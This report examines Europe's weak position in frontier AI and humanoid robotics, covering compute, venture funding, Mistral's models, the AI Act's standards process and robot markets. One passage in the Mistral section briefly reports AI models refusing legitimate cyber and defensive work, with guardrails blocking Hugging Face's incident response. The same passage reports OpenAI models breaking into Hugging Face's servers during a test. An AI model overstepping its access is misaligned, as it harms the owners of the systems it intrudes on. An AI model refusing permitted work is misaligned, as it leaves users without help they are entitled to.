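# Why European firms are underrepresented in frontier AI and robotics, and what that means for influence over safety norms

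## What counts as a frontier developer, a European firm and a safety norm

Frontier AI commonly means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, and the makers of the newest robots are mostly in the same two countries. Europe has strong universities, a rich market and its own AI law, but very few of these companies. This matters for safety because the people who build a technology usually have a large say in what counts as building it safely.

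One place where they do so is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that publishes guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Its board members come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Five of these companies have their headquarters in the United States, and Google DeepMind is a London laboratory with an American owner. The forum's list of announcements shows no new members since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum does not bar European firms, but it asks companies to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a record of safety work and are willing to contribute.

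The committee that drafts technical standards for the EU's AI law looks quite different. Its membership list is not public, so researchers at the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and public documents for people who said they took part. For *Bias baked in* (2025), they found 143, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones. But most European firms had one person there, while Microsoft and IBM had four each, and one expert recalled meetings where "I have been the only European in the room, period". The count depends on who mentions their committee work online, and it covers fewer than half of the 300-plus experts that the UN telecommunications agency's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives for the committee. It is still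 enough to show that the mix of participants varies a good deal from one body to another.

### Frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. That level rises as the technology improves, so a company must keep advancing to remain a frontier developer. Lawmakers want a definition they can measure, so California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the largest models, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

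Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the first model above the threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Most of those will be well behind the best, so the California law requires a state department to reconsider the definitions every year.

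Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is a better source of names. It covers five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (the former xAI). At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had the use of chips equivalent to about 615,000 Nvidia H100 processors, a standard unit for such comparisons, and OpenAI had about 1.74 million. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere between 1 and 2.5 million. The five do not exactly match the forum's members, which include Amazon and Microsoft but not SpaceXAI. Neither list includes a company with a European parent or a Chinese company, though several Chinese companies work close to the frontier.

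Raising the money for one very large training run would not be enough for a European company to reach the frontier, partly because the final run is the smaller expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and that 9.6% of it went on the final runs behind its released models. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, put 22.6% and 12.3% of their research computing into final runs. Most of the money therefore goes on finding out what works, which takes specialists who can choose the experiments and enough spare compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) to carry out the many experiments that fail. A government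 that gave a European company free machine time for a single enormous run would cover only a minority of the cost.

It also takes far more money than the product earns. Working from press reports, Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 costs at about $9.7 billion, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Research computing took $4.1 billion, running the models for customers took $2.7 billion, and staff and everything else took $2.9 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, about as much as its total costs for 2025.

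A developer does not have to own its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from cloud companies, so in principle a European company could do the same. But compute, money and specialists each depend on the other two. Investors put up sums like these because of a team's results, the team needs chips to get results, and nobody rents out chips on that scale to a company without money.

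A company some way behind the leaders may spend less on developing a model, because it can learn from them which ideas work and skip the ones that fail. If so, followers should put a larger share of their computing into final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

### Three meanings of "European firm"

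A firm can be European by its headquarters, its ownership or where its staff work. These usually coincide, but when they do not, the choice of definition changes the numbers. An example is the count of "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects by hand for technical advance, historical importance or citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute, assigns models to countries by their authors' institutions, and its count by organisation puts DeepMind's research under Google. It lists 12 notable models for Google in 2025 and one for Britain. If DeepMind's London staff worked on even two of the twelve, some work done in Britain was not counted as British.

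The right definition of a European firm depends on the question. For skills, jobs and physical infrastructure, where the work is done matters most. Stanford HAI lists Britain and Norway among the countries with partnerships in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which puts American-run computing on European soil. For influence over safety norms, headquarters and ownership matter more, because the people in control decide what the company signs and whether it releases a model.

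The standards committee's records also make it hard to tell which experts work for European firms. A company with branches in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each and send experts through all of them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, told the European Ombudsman in early 2026 that the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed an expert. An employee of an American company's Irish branch would therefore appear as Irish.

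Measures of Europe's strength in AI also depend on which countries they include. Stanford HAI counted two notable European models in 2025, against 50 American and 30 Chinese, and one of the two was British. Britain also accounts for $1.6 billion of the roughly $3.7 billion in public AI contracts that Stanford HAI traced across Europe between 2013 and 2024. Switzerland, which like Britain is outside the European Union, shares the world lead in AI researchers and developers per head with Singapore. Measures that exclude these two countries understate the continent's strength.

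A measure of European power that includes them has the opposite fault, because British and Swiss ministers have no vote on EU law. Norway adopts much of the EU's single-market law through the European Economic Area, also without a vote. The boundary is different for technical standards, because Britain's national standards body, BSI, still collects comments on draft European standards that support the EU's AI law. The sensible convention is to call a firm European if it is headquartered anywhere in Europe, including Britain, to state its owner and place of work separately where they differ, and to use "EU27" only for the EU's member states.

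### Four routes to a safety norm

A safety norm is any shared rule for making AI or robots safe, whether or not a court would enforce it. These rules arise in roughly four ways, which differ in who decides and what happens to someone who breaks them.

The simplest kind of safety norm is company policy. A developer writes a document, usually called a frontier safety framework, that sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The company alone decides what goes in the document and can change it at any time unless a law prevents it.

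Companies or governments can also make voluntary commitments together. The signatories decide on the wording, and the usual consequence of breaking a commitment is embarrassment. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Governments can decline to join such commitments, as the United States and Britain did with the declaration on inclusive AI that 60 countries endorsed at the Paris summit of February 2025.

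Committees of experts write technical standards at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Engineers have written product standards this way for over a century, and because robots are machines, it is the familiar route for them too. The experts work by consensus, and most have employers with an interest in the result. Standards are voluntary in themselves, but a customer may require compliance in a contract, and a law may attach consequences to it.

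Law is the route where legislators decide and the state enforces, but even laws vary in how strongly they bind companies. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is a small sum for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on chips. Companies also make their case to legislators. Of the 102 witnesses on AI who appeared before the US Congress in 2025, 37% came from industry, the largest group in Stanford HAI's count.

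A safety norm can start as company policy and become law. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as industry best practice, though not all of them reported enough. The law requires large frontier developers to write such a framework, publish it and comply with it. Each framework must also describe how the company takes account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", all of which industry helps to write.

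### The AI Act and its standards

The EU AI Act is the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to providers anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, according to the law firm Cooley's guide to the 2026 amendments. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, including "social scoring", which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Low-risk uses such as spam filters face few or no duties.

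Most of the text concerns the "high-risk" uses in between, in fields such as education, the workplace, the courts and critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, maintain the quality of their data and meet requirements on transparency and accuracy. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they were delayed partly so that companies could have the technical standards first.

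Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025. Those who develop the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks. Companies may sign a code of practice that sets out one accepted way to meet their duties, which apply whether or not they sign.

The standards carry so much weight because the Act gives little detail. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces the choice to base the Act's design on product-safety law rather than the EU's data-protection rules. This type of product-safety law sets essential requirements and leaves the details to engineers. For example, the Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable", and someone has to work out what that means for a tool that screens job applicants.

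Harmonised standards are meant to do that. The Commission requests them from the European standards bodies, which for the AI Act are CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and national members and other interested parties can comment on each one during an enquiry. A formal vote normally follows, but CEN and CENELEC (2025) have allowed AI standards to skip it after a favourable enquiry, a measure they describe as exceptional and temporary. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities treat it as complying with the matching part of the law. A company can comply in some other way, but it then has to demonstrate compliance itself.

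Private experts therefore write the content and the Commission can refuse it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not draft. The Commission judged ISO's existing standard for managing AI within an organisation unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management, for example, because the two rest on different ideas of risk. When it replied to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it had not cited any standard for the AI Act. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review has substance, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

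The standards that JTC 21 is drafting at the Commission's request cover high-risk systems, not the testing of frontier models. A European company could help write all of them without influencing how OpenAI or Anthropic tests whether a new model would help someone make a weapon.

### Two separate questions

Explaining why so few frontier developers and makers of advanced robots are European means looking at capital, markets, regulation and industrial history. How this affects Europe's influence depends on who decides on each of the four routes. Answering one question does not answer the other, though people often conflate them. Even if a shortage of investment explained the entire gap, the AI Act would still bind American companies that sell in Europe, and it would remain unclear whether that makes up for having no seat at the Frontier Model Forum. And even if the Act gave Europe all the influence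 it could want, that would not explain why no European company is on Epoch's list.

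## Models, computing power and venture funding in the United States, China and Europe

Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and two from Europe (one British, one French). Canada and Hong Kong had one each.

Epoch AI selects the models and later adds older ones it missed. Stanford HAI copied the list on 12 February 2026, six weeks after the end of the year, so some late releases may be missing. But the ratio of 50 to 2 would change substantially only if a great many European models were missing.

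A model is credited to every country where at least one of its authors is affiliated with an institution, which helps small countries. Europe could have gained credits through researchers who joined American or Chinese projects, but it was still credited with only two models.

American companies with laboratories in Europe are harder to classify. The tally by organisation counts DeepMind's research under Google and the Llama models under Meta, although Dealroom's *State of AI in Europe* (2026) traces Llama's invention to Paris. Dealroom, which tracks startups, was making a case for investing in Europe and had reason to look for hidden European achievements. Llama's Paris origin is real, but the parent company still decides what to release.

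Universities used to make Europe's position stronger. Oxford has produced 17 notable models since 2014, slightly more than MIT, and is the only European organisation among the twenty most prolific of that period. But companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 models in the 2025 data, while universities working alone produced one. The index's list of twenty leading organisations for 2025 includes no European ones.

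### Mistral and the newer European laboratories

A count of models does not measure their quality, and a continent could release only a few models that were all excellent. Europe's best candidate to do this is Mistral AI, which a former DeepMind researcher and two former Meta researchers founded in Paris in April 2023. Its latest model, Large 4, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the parameters, or weights, on 29 October, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Mistral described the preview as competitive with the strongest open models in the world and well ahead of any other open model from Europe or the United States.

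Independent tests put it somewhat lower. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The preview scored 38 on an earlier version of the index, the highest score of any model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. At least five Chinese models with open weights scored between 39 and 46. One of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, has about a third as many parameters as Large 4 and cost $0.25 per test task, compared with $1.13 for Large 4 at its list price.

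Mistral kept training the model through October with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns to favour the approaches that work. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three more weeks of this raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. That tied it with Z.ai's larger GLM-5.3, until then reputedly the best open model. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which customers can use only through Anthropic's service, scored 60.9%. These are Mistral's figures, but Artificial Analysis measured the preview at 27%, close to Mistral's 28%, which is some reason to trust the rest.

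Artificial Analysis has since moved to a new version of the index, and scores on the two versions are not comparable. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 on the new version, according to Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models. It does best in knowledge work (40.6) and worst in science (13.0), with coding at 18.9. In mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third. By early December a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models, but by Raschka's calculation it was still about three months behind the best closed models. Mistral is further behind and hardly counts as a frontier developer.

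The preview of Mistral's Large 4 did best in cybersecurity. It scored 82% on the CyberGym test, which Mistral calls the highest score of any model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, but both declined some of the tasks, and both beat Large 4 comfortably on the other two tests in Artificial Analysis's cyber index. So part of Mistral's lead comes from its rivals' safety restrictions. Some customers prefer a model without such restrictions. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using Anthropic's models, found that safety guardrails blocked much of the work, and switched to a Chinese open model.

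Mistral trained Large 4 on its own 10-megawatt cluster in France, which its vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, called "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Training xAI's Grok 3 drew more than 100 megawatts, and the world's AI data centres had a combined capacity of about 29,600 megawatts at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Coming within a few points of the Chinese open models on 10 megawatts is impressive, even for a follower that can learn from the leaders' failed experiments.

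In September 2026, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, which the company's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round, together with the Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity. Mistral expects annual recurring revenue above $1 billion this year and eventually wants to rely entirely on computing capacity it builds itself, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*.

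Mistral has raised far less than its American competitors. By June 2026, it had raised about $4 billion since its founding, against $186 billion for OpenAI and $161 billion for Anthropic, according to figures from the data company PitchBook reported in ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд* (2026). The September round brings Mistral's total to roughly $7.5 billion, about a twentieth of Anthropic's. That round, the largest in European history, would have covered about a third of Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

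Half of Europe's 2025 investment in "novel AI" went to Mistral, according to Dealroom figures reported by the Dutch news site IO+. Two newer companies have since raised large seed rounds, meaning their first substantial investment from outside. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun started in Paris after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Ineffable Intelligence, the London company of former DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised about $1 billion at around the same time. The next largest European seed round on Dealroom's list is $220 million.

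Both companies are pursuing alternatives to conventional chatbots. AMI Labs works on world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, and Silver is known for his work on reinforcement learning. Dealroom argues that the United States has won in general-purpose generative AI but that the contest over world models is still open. That may be right, but nobody can test it yet. Neither company had anything that scored higher than Large 4 when Artificial Analysis named it the best model from outside the United States and China, though an index of language-model tests might not measure what they are trying to do.

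The founders of all three companies came from American-owned laboratories. This fits Dealroom's estimate that Europe and the United States each have about 325,000 AI specialists, and that the three largest employers of those in Europe are American technology companies. Europe does not seem to be short of people who could build these models, but it is much shorter of chips.

### Computing power

The most widely quoted figure for Europe's share of the world's AI compute is 5%. Dealroom gives "<5%" and credits Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters, which are large groups of the processors that do most AI work. The dataset can include only clusters that outsiders know about, so it is bound to miss some, and it is unclear whether it misses more in Europe or elsewhere.

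The London venture capital firm Atomico gives Europe a slightly higher share. The 2026 edition of its annual report on European technology puts Europe at 7% of the world's computing capacity and the United States at 72%, according to Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026). A year earlier, Atomico's report put the combined share of the world's GPUs held by the United States and China at 87%, Euronews (2025) reported. That left 13% for Europe and all other countries, including Japan, India and the Gulf states. These figures are consistent with a European share between 5% and 7%.

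Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 processors. If Europe hosts 5% to 7% of that, it has the equivalent of 0.9 to 1.2 million. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.74 million at the time, more than all of Europe, even though the European figure includes chips that universities, banks and American cloud companies use.

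These shares are based on location, so they overstate what European companies control. Chips that OpenAI's Stargate project puts in Britain or Norway count as European no matter who uses them. A European company can also rent machines in Texas, which count as American, but that doesn't protect it if the American government restricts access. In June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Stock says customers in finance and manufacturing now worry most about losing access in this way.

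Europe looks much stronger when measured by its number of data centres. Stanford HAI counts 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China. Together with France, the Netherlands, Italy and Poland, Germany and Britain have 1,984, more than four times China's number. Dealroom cites an estimate that Europe hosts 16% of the world's data centres, over three times its share of AI compute. But most data centres store files and run ordinary business software, and Stanford HAI warns that its count takes no account of size or computing capacity, so the number of data centres has almost no bearing on who can train a large model.

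The European Commission wants to close part of the gap with public money. In March 2026 Dealroom described a €20 billion plan for four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 next-generation AI chips. By November the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was speaking of seven, for about €30 billion. Seven sites of that size would hold about 700,000 chips, each faster than an H100, a large addition to Europe's current stock. But the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it will pass 50 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2026, before the gigafactories can be running. Europe would need to expand its own stock at the same rate just to keep its present share.

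Europe also depends on foreign companies for chips. None of the five chip designers that Stanford HAI tracks (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) is European, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all the leading AI chips. Developers in the United States, Europe's main competitor, also depend on TSMC.

### Venture capital for AI

Venture capital, which investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares, is the usual way for a company without profits to pay for chips and specialists. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts venture investment in AI firms worldwide in 2025 at $258.7 billion, or 61% of all venture capital. American firms received $194 billion, firms in the EU27 $15.8 billion, Chinese firms $13.9 billion and British firms $13.8 billion. The EU27 and Britain together received $29.6 billion, a little less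 than a sixth of the American total.

A few huge deals account for much of this. The five largest in the world came to nearly $63 billion, more than twice what all the AI firms in the EU27 and Britain received, while the median deal was worth $5 million. Funding in Britain is also concentrated, on a smaller scale. Three deals made up about half of the year's total there, so one investor's decision could have moved Britain well up or down the table.

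Other organisations give different totals for Europe. Dealroom counts $21.8 billion of AI venture capital in 2025, up 58% on the year before. Atomico's *State of European Tech 2025* (2025) counts only $14 billion, against $146 billion for the United States. Dealroom's total for Europe is more than 50% higher than Atomico's, though both supposedly cover the same investment in the same year.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as an AI company. The OECD uses deal data from Preqin, a British data company, and identifies AI firms by Preqin's categories and an automated keyword search of company descriptions. A startup that sells accounting software and mentions machine learning may well qualify. Tech.eu (2026), a European technology news site, treats AI as one sector alongside fintech and healthtech, and counted only €5.9 billion in AI funding in the first half of 2026. Nearly every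 new software company now uses AI somewhere, so a broad definition includes almost all of them, while a narrow one excludes many that use it.

Dealroom's total is $7.8 billion smaller than the OECD's, and geographic coverage does not seem to explain the gap. The OECD's figures for the EU27 and Britain leave out Switzerland, while Dealroom includes it and counts Zurich among Europe's main AI centres, which should make Dealroom's total larger.

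Estimates of total European venture capital in 2025 differ widely. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (2026) gives €68.8 billion across all sectors, which is close to $80 billion. Atomico's figure is $50 billion, according to Journal du Net's *Méga-tours, croissance fulgurante, boom entrepreneurial… 5 enseignements sur la tech européenne* (2026). The same article lists PitchBook and Dealroom among Atomico's seven data suppliers, so Atomico had access to much the same deals and must have counted them differently. Atomico focuses on technology companies, while PitchBook's total covers venture deals of every kind. Comparing one firm's AI figure with the other's overall total would be meaningless. PitchBook's *2025 Annual European Venture Report*, by Rajan (2026), describes AI as the dominant force in European tech.

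Smaller technical choices also affect the funding figures. Many startups do not disclose how much they raised, so the OECD fills these gaps with a median value in some of its online data. Data companies also keep adding deals, especially small ones, long after the year ends. The OECD used Preqin data last updated on 1 January 2026, so its 2025 figures will probably rise.

The ratio of American to European funding varies much less between sources than the totals do. It is between six and seven to one in the OECD's data, ten to one in Atomico's, and seven to one in Dealroom's, where the United States accounts for 77% of the world's AI venture capital since 2023 and Europe for 11%. Atomico invests in European startups, and Dealroom's report calls for pension funds to put more money into them, so both gain if readers find the gap alarming. The OECD has no such stake, and its gap is the smallest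 of the three, though still very large.

### Venture capital per inhabitant

The OECD's totals are hard to compare because they cover populations of very different sizes. Dividing each total by population gives a rough amount per person, which the table below lists beside Stanford HAI's count of notable models.

| | AI venture capital, 2025 | Population | Per inhabitant | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
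| United States | $194 billion | about 342 million | about $570 | 50 |
| Britain | $13.8 billion | about 69 million | about $200 | 1 |
| EU27 | $15.8 billion | about 450 million | about $35 | 1 |
| China | $13.9 billion | about 1,405 million | about $10 | 30 |

Britain's venture funding per person is proportionally much closer to the American level than to the EU27's. The American figure is not quite three times the British one, which is nearly six times the EU27's. Britain's three giant deals widen its lead over the EU27, but without them it would still have about $100 per person, three times the EU27's figure. Britain also ranked high in 2024 for venture investment relative to the size of its economy, with Canada and behind only Israel and the United States. The EU27 and Britain received nearly the same total, so excluding Britain roughly halves the European sum while removing only about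 an eighth of the people. A single "European funding gap" therefore averages two quite different places.

Funding per inhabitant is a weak measure of who can train a frontier model. A training run costs the same in a small country as in a large one, so total funding matters more. Britain's $13.8 billion would buy the same number of chips if its population were larger. Funding per inhabitant is a better measure of how active a country's investors and founders are.

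The Chinese row is the easiest to misread. With $10 of venture funding per inhabitant, and a total slightly smaller than the EU27's, China produced 30 notable models to the EU27's one. The main reason is that venture capital pays for only part of Chinese AI, though Chinese engineers may also spend less to build a model. The OECD's venture figures leave out government spending and what companies spend on their own projects. Alibaba released 11 notable models in 2025, ByteDance 3, and Baidu and Ant Group one each, and all four are large companies that can fund research from the profits of their other businesses. Tsinghua, a state university, had 4, as did DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, which relied on outside investors, had 8 between them.

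The same omission affects the United States, though less. Google, Meta and Nvidia, which don't need venture capital, together released 17 notable models in 2025. So the country's lead in venture capital understates its lead in spending on models.

Companies and governments in Europe also invest in AI outside venture capital. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment within the EU27 came to as much as €294 billion in 2023, more than twice the venture capital that AI firms received worldwide that year. Most of this was companies and public bodies investing in AI for their own use, such as a car manufacturer installing AI to inspect its welds, rather than in training general-purpose models. Europe has no company like Google or Alibaba that trains frontier models with profits from another business. Venture capital is therefore probably a fair guide to what Europe spends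 on developing such models, though not to what China spends.

### Large rounds in 2026

European funding has risen sharply since then. Atomico expects investment in all European technology startups to reach $81 billion in 2026, 62% more than in 2025 and the most since the record $94 billion in 2021. According to Journal du Net, 13 European companies raised at least $1 billion in a single round in the first nine months of the year, more than in the previous four years combined. Tech.eu lists Ineffable Intelligence and Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres, among those that raised the most.

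Investment in European computing and AI startups rose even faster, more than doubling from about €8.2 billion to €17 billion, according to TecnoAndroid's *Startup tech europee, nel 2026 record di 40mila nuovi fondatori* (2026), which draws on Atomico's data to 30 September. American companies in the same fields raised about €245 billion, 14 times as much. In Atomico's 2025 edition, the American total for AI was about ten times the European one. The two editions may define the category slightly differently, but Europe appears to have lost ground despite doubling its investment, because American investment started from a much higher level and also grew quickly. Chinese investment is also accelerating, according to Tech.eu's account of the report, and Europe's share of the world total has fallen since its peak in 2022.

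Much of the European increase went to a few companies with famous founders. Mistral, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence together raised about $5.5 billion, more than a quarter of the €17 billion. If one such company moved to California or sold itself to an American buyer, next year's European figures would be noticeably lower. Meanwhile, the number of earliest-stage funding rounds fell by almost 30% between 2021 and 2025.

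## Robot makers in the United States, China and Europe

Europe is much stronger in robots than in language models, though mostly in the older kinds of robot. Its factories use many robots, and some of its firms make very good robot arms. Few European firms make humanoids, which are roughly human-shaped robots that move on legs or wheels and handle objects. Discussions of "European robotics" often don't distinguish between these activities, so articles can differ on whether Europe leads or lags.

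### Robots at work in factories

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation, an industry body in Frankfurt, put American installations at almost 38,500, ahead of Japan's 36,219 and South Korea's 30,000. Germany came fifth with just under 25,000.

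A ranking by country makes Europe look smaller than it is. Germany accounted for 41% of installations in the EU27, so the bloc installed about 60,000 robots, more than one and a half times as many as the United States and a tenth of the world total. But EU installations fell by 11% in 2025, as Popa reported in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026), while American installations rose by 12% and Chinese ones by 20%. Installations fell by 8% in Germany, 11% in Italy and 15% in Spain. One year's fall does not establish a long-term decline, and German installations still grew by an average of 2% a year between 2020 and 2025. India's grew by 27% a year over the same period, from a much lower base.

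Western Europe led in robot density in 2024, with 267 industrial robots in use for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 204 in North America and 131 in Asia, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*. Germany ranked third in the world with 449, behind South Korea and Singapore, and seven other Western European countries were in the top twenty.

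The regional comparison makes Europe look stronger than it is, because the North American average includes Mexico, which has only 62. The United States alone has 307, more than Western Europe and well above the EU27's 231. China has 166, but its figure rose 17% in a year, compared with 3% in Western Europe. If both rates continued, China would overtake Western Europe in 2028. Even so, Europe is not underrepresented among the users of robots.

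### Makers of robot arms

Most of these machines are stationary arms that weld, pick or assemble. The installation figures cover the robots installed in each country, regardless of who made them. ABB, a Swiss-Swedish group, and KUKA of Germany are long-established European makers. Universal Robots of Denmark is best known for collaborative arms, or "cobots", which are lighter and can work beside people.

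ABB and the Japanese company FANUC still dominate the market for expensive robot arms, while Chinese firms lead in cheap and mid-priced ones, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The United States has no arm maker of comparable size. In robot arms, Europe is ahead of the United States and competes mainly with Japan and, increasingly, China.

Chinese robot makers first outsold foreign suppliers in their home market in 2024, with a share of 57%. In 2025 they sold 195,000 robots there, 15% more than the year before, but their share fell to 55% because foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27%. Foreign firms sold about 159,000 robots in China, more than two and a half times as many as all the factories in the EU installed. The federation's total does not separate European suppliers from Japanese ones, so it doesn't show whether Europeans did well.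 The shift may be partly due to Chinese car plants, which installed 38% more robots than in 2024 and often need the more precise machines.

Companies from outside Europe own or have agreed to buy several robot makers based in Europe. The Chinese appliance maker Midea owns KUKA, the American company Teradyne owns Universal Robots, and ABB agreed in 2025 to sell its robotics division to SoftBank of Japan.

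European firms also make parts for other companies' robots. Schaeffler of Germany and two Japanese firms, THK and NSK, supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to a Chinese investment fund cited by MERICS. A humanoid needs more than 40 driven joints, compared with at most seven in an industrial arm, and a robot hand with 24 joints costs over $70,000, according to a paper by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3, reported in Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *70.000 Dollar für eine Hand*. The Fraunhofer researchers argue that European industry could earn money from humanoids without building a complete one.

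That hope is reasonable for the next few years, but less safe after that. China already has 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts, according to a Morgan Stanley count cited by MERICS. MERICS advises European companies to watch for Chinese firms that are working to replace Western and Japanese components, and compares this to electric cars, where cheap, state-supported Chinese products became good.

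### Counting humanoids

The market research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025, according to TechNode. AgiBot of Shanghai shipped 5,168, Unitree of Hangzhou 4,200 and UBTECH, another Chinese company, 1,000, together about 80% of the total. Chan reported in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (2026) that the American companies Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer. Chan also drew on Omdia but gave Unitree more than 5,000, so even one firm's estimates vary.

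The Chinese lead has since grown. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, estimates that makers worldwide shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier, and that over 97% came from Chinese makers, GDN Online reports. On those estimates, American, European, Japanese and Korean makers together shipped fewer than 600.

The percentages are uncertain because estimates of the number of humanoids vary widely. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sales in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. It counts only robots that look human and work autonomously in places designed for people, and it excludes consumer and military machines. At the high end, Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed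 about 20,000, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

China's industry ministry reports that the country's factories built around 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026. The half-year figure is more than twice the one that Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm, gives for worldwide shipments. Some of the robots may still be in warehouses, and the ministry may count machines that the firm would not call humanoid.

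Shipment figures are also a poor guide to how robots are used. A robot may go to a production line, a university, a dance show or a training centre where people steer it by remote control to collect data. Zhou thinks only a few thousand of the 20,000 are really working and that customers bought most of the others for entertainment. In the first nine months of 2025, Unitree earned nearly 74% of its humanoid revenue from research and education and about 9% from industry, according to its stock-market filings. Morgan Stanley found that state-owned enterprises placed many of China's orders that year. Part of the Chinese lead therefore reflects government enthusiasm rather than ordinary demand.

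Smart Analytics Global estimates that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier, though "commercial" could include robots that greet shoppers. Durability is also a problem, according to Sebastian Reitelshöfer, a robotics researcher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, who says that important parts of some Chinese models can wear out within weeks under heavy load.

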